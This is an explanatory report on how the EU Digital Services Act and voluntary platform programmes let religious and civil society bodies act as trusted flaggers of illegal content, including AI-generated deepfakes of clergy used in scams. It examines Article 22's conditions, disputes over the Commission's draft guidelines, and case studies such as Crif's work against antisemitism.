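# Religious and civil society bodies as flaggers of AI-generated content

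## What is a formal flagging role?

A formal flagging role is a standing arrangement in which a platform handles an outside body's reports about online content before those of ordinary users. Anyone can report a post on Facebook, YouTube or TikTok. Such a report, known as a notice or flag, identifies a specific item that may be illegal or break the platform's rules, and the platform decides what to do about it. Bodies with a formal role have a priority channel, often with a dedicated web form and a contact person. Child-protection hotlines, police units, consumer associations, anti-racism groups and some religious organisations hold such roles.

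In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on how online platforms handle illegal content and systemic risks, gives the flagging role a legal form. Under Article 22, national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators award the status of trusted flagger. Platforms also run voluntary programmes, whose members are called platform partners. Both trusted flaggers and platform partners now encounter AI-generated content, meaning images, audio, video or text that an AI system has made or substantially altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a realistic fake of a real person, place or event.

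### One video, from upload to appeal

Suppose a scammer uses AI to make a video of a well-known bishop recommending a heart medicine the bishop has never heard of, then posts the video on a large social network and pays the network to promote it.

Real clergy have had nearly the same experience. In June 2026 the bishopric of Morphou in Cyprus went to the police over a fake video of its bishop giving advice on joint conditions, Cyprus Mail reported in *Bishop of Morphou files cybercrime complaint over fake AI video* (2026). The OECD's *Deepfake videos of Portuguese bishops trigger diocese complaint* (2024) describes clips in which fake Portuguese prelates promoted an ointment, and its *Deepfake Video of Metropolitan Gavriil Used in Online Scam* (2026) describes a fake Bulgarian metropolitan advertising medicines. In the video examined by Vera Files' Philippine fact-check, *Ad of Catholic priest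 promoting cure for eye problems AI-manipulated*, a fake priest praises a drink that supposedly restores eyesight in 21 days, and viewers click through to WhatsApp for a "prescription". The sale then continues off the platform, so taking the video down no longer helps the buyer.

When a parishioner reports the fake video of the bishop, the adopted text of the DSA, as printed by the Council of the EU, requires the platform's form to allow for four things: an explanation of why the item is illegal, its exact location (usually a web address), the notifier's name and email, and a statement of good faith. The explanation matters most because a platform is generally not liable for what users post until it knows about it, and a notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A notice with only the words "This is fake"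 will probably not meet that standard, but one explaining that the bishop never made the recording and that it is a fraudulent advertisement for an unlicensed medicine might.

The platform must confirm receipt of a notice. A priority channel mainly affects how long the notice then waits. The DSA requires "timely" handling of ordinary notices but sets no number of hours. *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, shows what can happen to a report in an ordinary queue. A deepfake of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário advertised a gambling app on Facebook. The post drew over 600,000 views and more than 50 user reports. Meta did not prioritize the report or the later appeal for human review, and removed the post only after the Board picked up the case.

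The platform would have to give a trusted flagger's notice about the bishop priority over the parishioner's and decide on it without undue delay. Husovec (2024) points out in *Fair Moderation Process* that this priority applies only within the flagger's designated area of expertise, so an anti-racism group with trusted flagger status for hate speech gets no legal priority when it reports a medicine advert. The DSA also exempts micro and small platforms from the duty. The bishop's own office gets priority only if it has trusted flagger status or persuades a body that has it to take up the case.

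Priority makes much less difference at the next stage, review. YouTube states that it applies the same standards to a partner's flag as to anyone else's. The harder problem for a reviewer is knowing whether the person shown really said what the video claims. Meta told the Oversight Board that it leaves fake-celebrity scams to specialist teams because somebody has to check that the celebrity did not really endorse the product. The Board thought ordinary reviewers could have caught the Ronaldo video because the voice and lips were out of sync. In a better fake they would match, and the reviewer would need confirmation from outside the platform. If the video shows a bishop, the bishop's office can say whether it is real in one phone call.

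If the platform removes the video, it must give the uploader a statement of reasons setting out the restriction, the facts, the legal or contractual ground, and whether a notice prompted the decision. The platform names the notifier only "where strictly necessary". It does not have to provide a statement for deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a scammer who floods the network with copies may not receive one. The procedure is weakest against such copies because, as Husovec explains, a notice under the DSA covers specific existing items and does not require the platform to keep the same video from being uploaded again.

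The scammer can then complain to the platform about a removal, or the notifier about a refusal to remove, free of charge and for at least six months. Either can also turn to out-of-court dispute bodies and the courts. Appeals can undo a flagger's work. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) draws on interviews with seven trusted flagger organisations. One interviewee described large pages that platforms had taken down three times and were now restoring again. The same interviewee's organisation also helped credible accounts return after abusive reports had brought them down.

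### Degrees of power

The platform made every decision about the bishop's video. Other arrangements leave it less room, and the word "flagger" covers many of them.

An ordinary complaint is the weakest kind of flag. It obliges the platform to review it and respond, and it can expose the platform to liability if the illegality is plain. A priority notice is supposed to get a faster response. The German consumer federation vzbv, a trusted flagger since June 2025, reported a fake animal sanctuary that sold "handmade" shoes for 25 euros when the same shoes cost 3 euros on the marketplace Temu. Facebook took seven days to react, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*, and AliExpress deleted none of the three products that vzbv reported to it in 2025.

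Platforms obey some notices in practice. *On "Trusted" Flaggers* (Appelman and Leerssen, 2022) gives copyright as the clearest case: several large platforms comply automatically with requests from certain rights-holders and review them afterwards, if at all. Analysts at child-abuse hotlines add an image's digital fingerprint to a shared database, and platforms then block matching uploads without needing a notice for each post. As Appelman and Leerssen write, "The more a party is trusted, the less it needs to flag". Platforms may also obey police requests in practice, because they weigh a letter from the police differently from one from a parishioner, even when neither is binding.

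Outsiders cannot tell whether a platform simply obeys a flagger's notices or gives them priority in review. The removal rate is the share of notified items that a platform takes down or blocks. A rate of 90% could mean that the flagger is accurate or that the platform has stopped checking. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know whether a reviewer looked at each item and how often reviewers rejected a notice.

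A body can also advise a regulator. Lina Ehrig, who heads vzbv's digital team, sits on the advisory board of the German supervisory authority. Members of such a board don't take down posts, but they can influence how the authority treats platforms and flaggers. The strongest power is the removal order, a binding decision by a court or public authority. The DSA covers orders and notices in separate articles. A religious body can issue an order only where a state has given it that power.

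### Who creates the role, and who fills it

Digital Watch's *EU launches consultation on trusted flagger guidelines under the DSA* reports that the DSA's scheme had more than 70 trusted flaggers by mid-2026. The scheme covers only illegal content, while voluntary programmes mostly enforce the platform's own rules, and the two routes are separate. Google has one set of forms for trusted flaggers' notices of illegal content in the EU and another, open by invitation, for reports of policy violations from anywhere in the world. A body that wanted to report the bishop's video both as illegal advertising and as a breach of YouTube's scam rules would need to use both. YouTube's partners sign a non-disclosure agreement, and YouTube can turn applicants away, change the requirements or suspend the whole programme at its sole discretion. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers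 and Commission's draft guidelines*, reports that a European Commission study found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 run by platforms, 12 by civil society and four by governments.

States also create flagging roles, mainly police units that refer content to platforms as possible breaches of the platforms' terms. Europol, the EU's police agency, referred 26,262 items in 2019, according to Appelman and Leerssen. These categories overlap, since public authorities may apply for trusted flagger status and YouTube accepts government agencies as flaggers, although it may apply more scrutiny to organisations from countries with a history of human rights abuses or speech suppression.

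The bodies that fill these roles have different kinds of knowledge. A religious authority rules on doctrine for a faith, and it knows who speaks for that faith and what its officials have said. The OECD's *Egyptian Authorities Warn Against AI-Generated Deepfake Videos* (2024) reports that Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's state fatwa body, warned of deepfakes of the Grand Mufti, one of its own officials. A religious authority may also judge a sermon heretical, but a platform reviewer would be wrong to treat that religious judgment as a finding that the sermon is illegal.

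A community organisation represents or protects members of a faith without ruling on doctrine. Its staff know the slurs, the coded images and the history behind them, in the language people post in. Husovec observes that German organisations are unlikely to police hate speech in Slovak, so each country has to build its own organisations. Other NGOs bring technical knowledge. Hotline analysts know the law on abuse images, and vzbv's staff knew where else the shoes were on sale. A consumer group may write the better notice for the medicine video, provided someone from the bishopric confirms that the bishop never appeared in it.

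### From YouTube's volunteers to European law

A British police unit began referring content to platforms in 2010, but accounts of trusted flagging often begin with YouTube. In 2012, YouTube noticed that certain users reported rule-breaking videos with unusual accuracy, and it gave them a tool for flagging many at once. YouTube later put their accuracy at over 90%, three times that of the average flagger. The police unit soon joined the programme. Press coverage in 2014 started an argument about censorship that has continued since. Buckley, writing for the technology site Engadget, counted about 200 members, fewer than ten of them government agencies. Tubefilter (2014) reported Google's reply that no government could use the tools to remove videos itself. It also reported that YouTube removed or age-restricted 90% of flagged videos.

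In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed an EU code of conduct on hate speech and promised reporting channels for civil society groups. In the 2021 monitoring round, notices sent through those channels were only slightly more likely to lead to removal than notices from ordinary users. Germany's network enforcement law of 2017 let outside bodies submit complaints but gave those complaints no priority. YouTube dropped its individual volunteers in 2022 and kept NGOs and government agencies, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube is axing all individual volunteers from its Trusted Flagger program* (2022). Google now calls its partners "priority flaggers" to avoid confusion with the legal status of trusted flagger.

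According to Husovec, the DSA took up the idea because the older EU rules required platforms to treat careless and careful notifiers alike, which gave notifiers an incentive to send more notices rather than better ones. Priority rewards careful notifiers, and a regulator can withdraw it from a flagger whose notices turn out to be inaccurate.

### Three readings of trusted flagging

Appelman and Leerssen, writing while the DSA was still a draft, sorted the debate into three accounts of what these arrangements do.

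Supporters say these bodies add expertise. Platforms moderate from a distance and miss local context, and minorities in particular struggle to get abuse taken seriously. A body that knows the community can supply that context and speak for people whom the platform would otherwise ignore. But the two scholars could find no obvious funding model for this work. The organisations that Sekwenz and colleagues recruited for interviews in late 2025 had income from sources such as governments, donations and membership fees, but they struggled to fund flagging alongside their existing work. One said it had no budget for its DSA work.

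Critics say that flaggers hold unaccountable power. A flagger's job is to get content removed, and nothing in the job requires it to defend lawful speech. Appelman and Leerssen found that the arrangements served mainly police and copyright holders, who had the means to flag at scale. Users rarely learned that a trusted flagger had caused a removal, so they could not contest the flagger's role. The DSA has since addressed some of these problems for trusted flaggers, who must publish annual reports and can lose their status. It did little about platform partners, and YouTube's non-disclosure agreement remains in force. The criticism therefore applies more to the voluntary programmes than to the legal one.

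On the remaining account, flagging is mostly a signal of inclusion, and platforms gain goodwill from partnerships that barely affect their operations. The evidence is how much content platforms find on their own. TikTok's automated systems found 96.4% of what it removed in the first half of 2020 before any user reported it, and Facebook's figure for hate speech in 2021 was 96.5%. These rates are high, but they cover only content that the platforms removed, so they excluded the Ronaldo deepfake during the months it stayed online. If outside bodies matter, they will matter for items like that one, which automated systems miss and a person with the right knowledge can identify at once.

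This debate produces two claims that can be tested with evidence. The first is that formal flagging roles reduce harm from AI-generated content. For that to be true, a body has to recognise the fake and have grounds to report it, the platform has to act before most of the audience has seen it, and new copies must not replace it. The second is that such roles enable the censorship of minorities. The digital-rights group EFF worries that a badly run system could encourage over-removal, the taking down of lawful content that breaks no platform rule, and give governments too much influence over speech. For the second claim to be true, platforms have to give in to complaints about lawful posts, and the problem is most serious where the people who wrote the posts cannot find out who complained. Both claims could be true of the same organisation. A diocese that reports the fake bishop could later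 use the same channel to report a breakaway congregation's genuine sermon.

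## What does EU law require of a trusted flagger?

Article 22 of the DSA determines whether a diocese could hold a legal priority channel in the EU. The article has only eight paragraphs, and much of the wording is open to interpretation, so several national regulators wrote guides for applicants. On 29 May 2026, the European Commission also published draft guidelines meant to make practice more uniform.

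The Commission had apparently not adopted a final version of its trusted flagger guidelines by mid-November. In its *Targeted consultation* (2026), it promised one for the second half of the year, but Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, was still describing a draft on 18 November. A day later, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), on which the national regulators sit, reported on online scams and election guidelines without mentioning trusted flaggers. The final version will not be binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority over what Article 22 means. The German digital industry association BVDW (2026) nevertheless expects regulators and auditors to treat the guidelines as a compliance benchmark.

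### Who may apply

Any "entity" may apply, which rules out individuals. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the regulation, mention police referral units, Europol, child-abuse hotlines and organisations that report racist content. The *Article 22 Trusted Flaggers Guidance Document* (2024) from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, adds trade unions, fact-checkers and alliances of several bodies. The recitals also encourage industry associations to apply on behalf of their members. Under the recitals, the overall number of trusted flaggers should be "limited", because priority has little effect if everybody has it, but the DSA sets no quota.

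These requirements do not exclude a diocese, a Jewish community council or a mosque federation. However, the applicant must be based in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, which warned about deepfakes of the Grand Mufti, therefore could not apply from Cairo. It would have to send ordinary notices or join a platform's voluntary programme.

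An applicant also chooses the areas in which it wants priority. Regulators drew up a common list, which the Irish guide reproduces. The "illegal speech" heading includes defamation, discrimination, hate speech, threats and Holocaust denial. Blasphemy and false doctrine are not on the list, although it is only indicative and each heading ends with "other".

### Expertise, and the case of La Team Moore

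The applicant must show particular expertise and competence in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content. Notifying was the deciding issue in a French case.

La Team Moore is an association that hunts child sex offenders online. Its volunteers pose as children, collect evidence on the adults who approach them, and pass it to the justice system. It applied for trusted flagger status in France, but the regulator, Arcom, refused on 11 December 2024. La Team Moore then asked France's highest administrative court to annul the refusal.

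The Conseil d'État (2025) rejected the request on 17 October 2025, in case no. 501359. Its judgment does not set out Arcom's reasons, so the court's reasoning is the better guide to the law. The court acknowledged that the association relied on its experience with online sexual offences against minors, but found nothing in the file to show particular expertise in reporting illegal content, especially child abuse material, to hosting services and platforms. The association had no significant experience of that work and had not shown that its members had the necessary skills. The court therefore concluded that Arcom had applied the conditions correctly.

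The judgment is short, and the court did not select it for its official reports, so it may have little bearing on cases with different facts. Its reasoning still matters for religious bodies. A bishop's office is well placed to know whether the bishop made a recording, but on the court's reading that knowledge is not enough for trusted flagger status. The office would also have to show that it can write notices that identify the item, name the law it breaks and persuade a platform. It could build a record of doing so through ordinary notices, which do not require that status, or through a voluntary programme.

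National guides give more detail on the evidence applicants should provide. Arcom's *Guide de candidature au statut de signaleur de confiance* lists knowledge of the relevant national and EU law, technical expertise in the type of content, and skill with digital tools. Coimisiún na Meán asks for staff qualifications, written procedures for detecting and reporting content, and any reports on earlier work. Letters of recommendation from platforms also count. In its draft guidelines, the Commission accepts automated detection tools as evidence of expertise if people oversee them properly. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, wants the final version to mention AI-assisted tools explicitly.

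### Independence from platforms, but from whom else?

A trusted flagger must also be independent "from any provider of online platforms". Otherwise, a platform could sponsor a flagger that reports content on rival platforms more eagerly than content on its own. Arcom applies the condition to decisions, staff and money. No platform may supervise the flagging, and platform funding may not make up most of the budget and must serve specific, clearly defined purposes. The Commission's draft guidelines describe platform funding as "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence. BVDW and Euroconsumers both welcomed this. The Commission's position matters because flagging is chronically short of money.

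Article 22 requires trusted flaggers to be independent of online platforms, but does not expressly require independence from governments, churches or political parties. Article 21 sets a broader requirement for the out-of-court bodies that settle moderation disputes, which must also be independent of the users and notifiers whose disputes they hear. So the legislators could require broader independence when they wanted to, although even Article 21 does not mention governments or religious bodies.

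The DSA's independence condition does not require trusted flaggers to be independent of governments, parties or churches. This omission was partly unavoidable, because a police unit cannot be independent of the state, or a diocese of its church. The recitals list police units as possible trusted flaggers, and a rule that excluded police units and dioceses would also exclude many of the bodies with the relevant knowledge. But a ministry or party could place a loyal organisation in the scheme without breaching the condition. Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe told Jahangir that the DSA has no explicit safeguards against government overreach through trusted flaggers.

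In practice regulators can examine such ties under the remaining condition, objectivity. The Commission's consultation page states that only impartial organisations "free from political or other undue influence" can qualify. Paragraph 42(a) of the draft guidelines tells regulators to check for such influence, but the *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* objects that the draft does not explain what the check involves. The submission comes from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups. Ireland's regulator goes further by requiring a director's sworn statement that no funder, including a ministry, church or platform, has attached conditions that would affect the applicant's independence or the impartiality of its decisions.

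None of these checks directly concerns doctrine. A church-run flagger could be free of political influence, fund itself and still want a breakaway preacher taken offline. The duty to explain why an item is illegal should stop it, because heresy is not an offence under EU law and a notice that complains only of heresy gives a platform no legal ground to act.

### Diligent, accurate and objective work

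Under the last condition, a trusted flagger must submit notices "diligently, accurately and objectively". Arcom looks for accurate, good-quality notices and enough staff, equipment and money to keep producing them. It also looks for a clear commitment to users' safety and rights. Coimisiún na Meán asks to see the applicant's policies on corrections and complaints. These requirements favour organisations with paid staff, although the DSA does not mention size.

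The sharpest dispute over the draft guidance concerns applicants that flag for profit. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says* that companies and holders of intellectual property rights may obtain the status, but that regulators should examine them and the safeguards for their independence and objectivity more closely. BVDW argues that the Commission has no basis for this extra scrutiny, because Article 22 does not distinguish between public, non-profit and commercial applicants. It wants regulators to judge the quality of an applicant's notices instead, which would also guard against large numbers of automated, error-prone reports.

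BVDW is right about the wording, but the regulator has to assess objectivity somehow, and a company that earns money by getting its clients' rivals off a marketplace has a reason to exaggerate its claims. The same is true of anyone with a stake in the result, including a church that reports its critics. It would be odd for the regulator to examine a trademark firm's motives more closely than those of a religious or political body.

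Companies already hold trusted flagger status. The Finnish firm behind Someturva, a service for victims of online harassment, has had it since June 2024, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) cites Someturva as an example of the scheme in practice.

### The award, and where it counts

The Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the applicant is established awards trusted flagger status. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, aims to decide within three to four months of receiving a complete application and gives written reasons either way. In the draft, the Commission proposes a common application form and warns regulators against burdensome procedures and unnecessary requests for evidence.

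Article 22 sets no expiry date for trusted flagger status, but the French regulator, Arcom, awards it for three years and then checks whether the organisation has changed significantly, published its annual reports and avoided a significant number of poor notices. The Global Network Initiative argues that awarding the status indefinitely is risky because a new government or funder can change an organisation after it is approved. It wants flaggers with government ties to reapply every two years. France already does something similar for all flaggers, which suggests that regular reviews are practical.

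Trusted flagger status granted in one member state applies throughout the EU, on every platform that Article 22 covers. For example, a platform based in Dublin gives priority to notices from a flagger approved in Vienna. The flagger may be less competent to judge content from other countries, however, since a post can be illegal in one member state and lawful in another. Arcom therefore limits the status to countries whose language and legal system the applicant has shown it knows. In a joint reply to the Commission, EFF and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 warned platforms against relying on a flagger's notice to judge legality across borders.

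On 6 November 2026 there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 of the 27 member states, according to Commission figures Jahangir reports. They include child-protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, consumer organisations, fact-checkers and anti-piracy firms. A few are public authorities, such as the financial supervisors of Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal, but none is a police force or an EU agency.

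The Commission's list from spring 2026, which contained 71 bodies, shows how uneven the spread was:

| Trusted flaggers per state | Member states |
|---|---|
| 10 | Italy |
| 8 | Austria, France |
| 5 | Lithuania |
| 4 | Germany, Greece, Netherlands |
| 3 | Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Romania |
| 2 | Denmark, Latvia, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| 1 | Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta |
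| 0 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Poland, Spain |

Population does not explain how many trusted flaggers each country had. Lithuania, with fewer than three million people, had more than Germany, and Spain and Poland had none. About a third of the 71 bodies worked on intellectual property, and a similar share on illegal speech.

The gaps matter in cases like that of the Bishop of Morphou, whose office went to the police over a fake video that gave medical advice. Cyprus had no trusted flagger on the spring list, so the office had none to ask for help in its own country. Because the status works across borders, it could have approached a flagger in Greece, where the research foundation FORTH runs a hotline that covers scams and fraud, among other areas. FORTH shares the office's language, but it would have needed to know Cypriot law, and Article 22 does not oblige a flagger to take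 on a case.

### Priority, and the platform's decision

Platforms must take "technical and organisational measures" so that notices from trusted flaggers get priority and a decision "without undue delay". As with ordinary notices, the DSA sets no fixed deadline. According to the recitals, expert notices are expected to take less work and so be handled faster, but the time will vary with the type of content, the quality of the notice and the platform's systems.

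As a rough measure, the Commission proposes in its draft that platforms should, on average, process a trusted flagger's notices faster than other notices about the same type of illegal content. BVDW prefers the median because a few hard cases can distort an average. If a platform settles nine notices in one day each and a tenth in 90 days, the average is almost ten days and the median is one. But the median does not reflect the long wait for the victim in the tenth case, so a regulator would learn more from seeing both figures.

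The Commission also wants platforms to have dedicated contact points with enough staff, secure ways to verify that a notice comes from the flagger, and an interface through which software can submit notices. BVDW objects that Article 22 lets the Commission write guidelines on awarding, suspending and revoking trusted flagger status, but not on how platforms handle notices. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026), the Commission partly concedes the point by separating its guidance on the status from "further interpretative guidance" on the other paragraphs of Article 22. Platforms could therefore resist the technical recommendations without clearly breaking the law.

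BVDW points out that the DSA does not make clear whether a flagger's priority starts when a regulator awards the status or when the flagger appears in the Commission's public database. No one has to alert platforms when a flagger joins, changes its area of expertise or loses its status, so a platform that rarely checks the database could ignore a new flagger for weeks or keep giving priority to a suspended one.

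The platform still decides what to do about a notice that receives priority. Under the text printed by the Council of the EU, it must judge every notice in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", whoever submits it. In paragraph 83 of the draft, the Commission states that priority must not pre-empt the platform's independent assessment. Trusted flagger status therefore gives an organisation no power to remove a post, block an account or learn who runs it. A platform may reject a trusted flagger's notice and accept a parishioner's notice about the same video if the parishioner explained the illegality better.

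The same test determines whether a notice can make a platform liable, whoever sends it. A trusted flagger will probably meet the test more often because it knows what to write. That may make platforms readier to comply with its notices, which would give it influence even without legal force.

Euroconsumers cites the Commission's estimate that trusted flaggers send about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive. According to BVDW, many smaller platforms have received very few notices from trusted flaggers, and some have received none.

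### Annual reports, suspension and revocation

In return for priority handling of its notices, a trusted flagger must publish a report at least once a year and send it to the regulator. The report must give the number of notices by platform, type of allegedly illegal content and action the platform took, and explain how the flagger protects its independence. It must not contain personal data.

The report that a trusted flagger must publish shows how often platforms agreed with its notices. The required figures don't include how many removals platforms later reversed on appeal, which would be a better measure of accuracy. The Commission's draft template would add some detail, including the law that the flagger invoked and whether the platform disputed the notice. According to the Global Network Initiative, the draft covers only independence from platforms. The group wants flaggers to also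 disclose how they stay independent of police and other state bodies.

The process for removing a flagger's status usually starts with a platform. If a platform has information that a trusted flagger has sent "a significant number" of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must inform the regulator and supply the evidence. That evidence can include successful complaints by users whose posts the platform wrongly removed. If the regulator decides there are legitimate reasons to investigate, it must suspend the status until the investigation ends.

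The regulator may also open an investigation on its own initiative or on information from anyone else, so a minority congregation can complain about a flagger that targets it. Article 22 does not expressly require the regulator to suspend the flagger's status during such an investigation, though Arcom's guide provides for suspension in any investigation. If the regulator finds that the flagger no longer meets the conditions, it must revoke the status after giving the organisation a chance to respond.

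The procedure has two weak points. The DSA does not define "a significant number", so a flagger that sends thousands of sound notices and a few malicious ones against the same small group might never reach the threshold. The procedure also relies on platforms to notice errors. A platform that removes whatever a trusted flagger reports, without checking, will have little to tell the regulator unless users complain.

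Flaggers worry that they could lose the status too easily. Euroconsumers wants regulators to distinguish a first concern from repeated or systemic failures and to give flaggers enough time to reply. EFF and ARTICLE 19 point out that civil society groups may face retaliation for their work and ask for protection against abusive campaigns. An opponent could send a regulator many complaints about an anti-racism group. The requirement of legitimate reasons should filter out many such complaints, but a suspension would hurt even a flagger that the regulator later cleared.

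Under a separate rule in Article 23, a platform must stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone, trusted flagger or not, who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones and has been warned. Under the recitals, a notice is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that it is baseless without any substantive analysis. A crude campaign of false reports would meet that standard, but a well-written notice that misstates a member state's blasphemy law probably would not.

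### Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has no general trusted flagger status. The regulator, Ofcom, included a narrower version in its codes of practice, which recommend that large services with a medium or high risk of fraud give a dedicated reporting channel to certain official bodies, including the City of London Police, the tax authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. A British diocese reporting a scam that impersonates a bishop would have to go through one of these bodies or use the ordinary form.

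The Act does give civil society another tool, the super-complaint. A body that meets the government's eligibility criteria can complain to Ofcom about features of a service, or conduct by its provider, that cause significant harm to users or the public, or significant damage to users' freedom of expression. The body cannot use a super-complaint to get a particular video removed, but it can use one to challenge a platform that repeatedly fails to detect fake clergy or keeps removing a minority's lawful sermons. Article 22 gives trusted flaggers no comparable right.

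US law has no equivalent of trusted flagger status. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what users post, even after a notice, so a notice has much less legal weight than in the EU. Copyright is the main exception. Since 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. That request must come from the person shown or someone acting for them, and the Act gives no notifier priority over another. An American religious organisation that wants its reports handled first has to persuade the platform to admit it to a voluntary programme.

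## Which religious and community bodies already hold such roles?

A few religious organisations in Europe already hold trusted flagger status, but only one represents a religious community. The European Commission's spring 2026 list of 71 trusted flaggers includes a federation of Jewish institutions in France, a helpline run by a Catholic charity in Luxembourg and an Italian association founded by a priest. Two other listed bodies, in France and Romania, work on antisemitism or the Holocaust but are not religious. By then, no religious authority, such as a bishops' conference, a rabbinate or a fatwa council, had the status.

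| Body | Status since | Areas of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Elie Wiesel Institute, Romania | 4 November 2024 | Illegal speech |
| Crif, France | 16 April 2025 | Cyber violence; illegal speech; risk for public security |
| Licra, France | 23 July 2025 | Illegal speech; risk for public security |
| Caritas Jeunes et Familles, Luxembourg | 29 July 2025 | Data protection and privacy; illegal speech; protection of minors; risk for public security |
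| Meter, Italy | 28 October 2025 | Cyber violence; data protection and privacy; protection of minors |

None of the five has priority for scams and fraud, the area that most obviously covers fake-clergy adverts. If the Bishop of Morphou's office had asked Meter to report the fake video of him, Meter would have had to argue that the video misused his personal data.

### A priest's association, a helpline, an institute and a league

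The Commission lists Meter as "Associazione METER ETS di Don Fortunato di Noto", after the Sicilian priest who founded it. Meter searches the internet for child abuse material and reports it to the police and service providers. Its Catholic origins do not affect what it may flag. "ETS" means it is a registered non-profit, which lets it collect donations and a share of the income tax that Italians can assign to charities. The Commission does not publish flaggers' budgets, and Article 22 does not require flaggers to publish accounts, so outsiders often have only clues such as legal status about who funds them.

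Luxembourg's only trusted flagger on the spring list was the Kanner-Jugendtelefon, a helpline for children and young people run by a Catholic charity. Its areas include illegal speech, and its contact address for notices belongs to BEE SECURE, the government's internet safety programme, which the state and the EU fund. A Jewish or Muslim resident who wants a local flagger to report a hateful post therefore has to go to a Catholic charity's service. This may matter little in practice, because the helpline assesses reports against criminal law and does not speak for Catholics.

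The Elie Wiesel Institute is a Romanian state body, founded in 2005 to study the Holocaust in Romania and funded from the national budget. Romanian law bans Holocaust denial and the promotion of fascist organisations and symbols. A historian who recognises a slogan of the Iron Guard, Romania's interwar fascist movement, can explain in a notice why an apparently harmless phrase may be illegal. State funding did not prevent the institute from becoming a trusted flagger, because the DSA requires independence only from platforms.

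Licra, the International League against Racism and Antisemitism, is a secular French association that dates from the 1920s and is a trusted flagger in two areas. The first covers speech offences under France's press law. The second is "risk for public security". Licra (2026) explains in its first activity report as a trusted flagger, which covers October 2025 to February 2026, that it uses this heading only for the offence of glorifying terrorism. Licra has members and donors, and an EU grant paid for an earlier round of its monitoring.

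### Crif at work

Crif, the Representative Council of French Jewish Institutions, is the clearest case of a community organisation with the status. Sophie Taïeb, who runs its cybersecurity work, described its flagging under oath in June 2025 to a French National Assembly inquiry into TikTok's effects on minors. She said Crif was founded in 1943 and brings together 65 associations. Its statutory mission includes fighting antisemitism and other forms of hatred. The inquiry's chairman asked witnesses to declare any pay from digital companies, and Taïeb mentioned none.

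The public sends Crif several thousand reports a year by email, web form and direct message. The team handles them all by hand, and Taïeb decides which go to the platforms, to Pharos (the French authorities' portal for reporting illegal content) or to both. The most common categories include Holocaust denial, racial or religious discrimination, glorification of terrorism and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

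Taïeb put Crif's removal rate at about 90% across all platforms. She attributed this to careful selection, since Crif reports only content that breaks French law or a platform's own rules. The "several thousand" reports are those Crif receives, and she did not say how many notices it sends. The 90% also includes lawful posts that break a platform's rules, while trusted flagger status covers only illegal ones. Licra has put its first report as a flagger online, but a similar report from Crif is hard to find, so Taïeb's testimony remains the best source of figures on Crif.

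Her examples show more clearly than the figures what a community organisation can add. One TikTok video of a family dancing at a bar mitzvah, the Jewish coming-of-age celebration, had drawn 3,500 comments, including "Papy, va à la douche" ("Grandpa, go to the shower") and a joke about gas coming out of the grandfather's mouth. An automated filter might treat the shower comment as a rude remark about an old man, but anyone who knows that the Nazis disguised gas chambers as showers will recognise it as a joke about murdering Jews.

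Crif's staff also have to find the content. On X, Taïeb can search for posts that use a particular word. TikTok's search does not find words spoken in a video, so she relies on reports from the public and on TikTok's recommendations, which show her more antisemitic videos because she has already watched so many. Users also get past TikTok's warning on searches for praise of Hitler by replacing letters in his name with numbers and punctuation marks.

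Even so, TikTok often disagreed with her or acted slowly. Two accounts had names that translate as "gasser of Jews", and TikTok told her that neither broke its rules. In such cases she emailed a contact at TikTok France, but she could not do that every time she did not understand a decision. When a young woman filmed herself telling Jews that they would all burn in hell, TikTok took several days to remove the video and several more to suspend the account, and the woman soon returned with a new one.

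Crif had been a partner of TikTok, X, Meta and Google for ten years, and the TikTok channel that Taïeb described was for voluntary partners. More than two months after Arcom gave Crif trusted flagger status under the DSA, TikTok had still not set up its channel for trusted flaggers.

The inquiry was already examining AI-generated content as part of the problem. At the same hearing, the political scientist Hugo Micheron said that the first French-language Islamic State video made entirely with AI had appeared in 2024. The journalist Valentin Petit described AI clips of terrorists dancing in front of the places they had attacked. Such clips may count as glorifying terrorism, which Crif already reports, but Taïeb did not say how many of Crif's notices concerned AI-generated content.

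### Can a political body flag objectively?

Crif also takes sides in politics. On 12 June 2025, eight weeks after it became a trusted flagger, it called on France not to recognise a Palestinian state. Before the 2024 European elections, it accused the left-wing party La France Insoumise of a "strategy of chaos" and counted a Palestinian flag held up in parliament among the party's provocations. In the French parliamentary elections that followed, Crif's position was "No extreme right, no extreme left".

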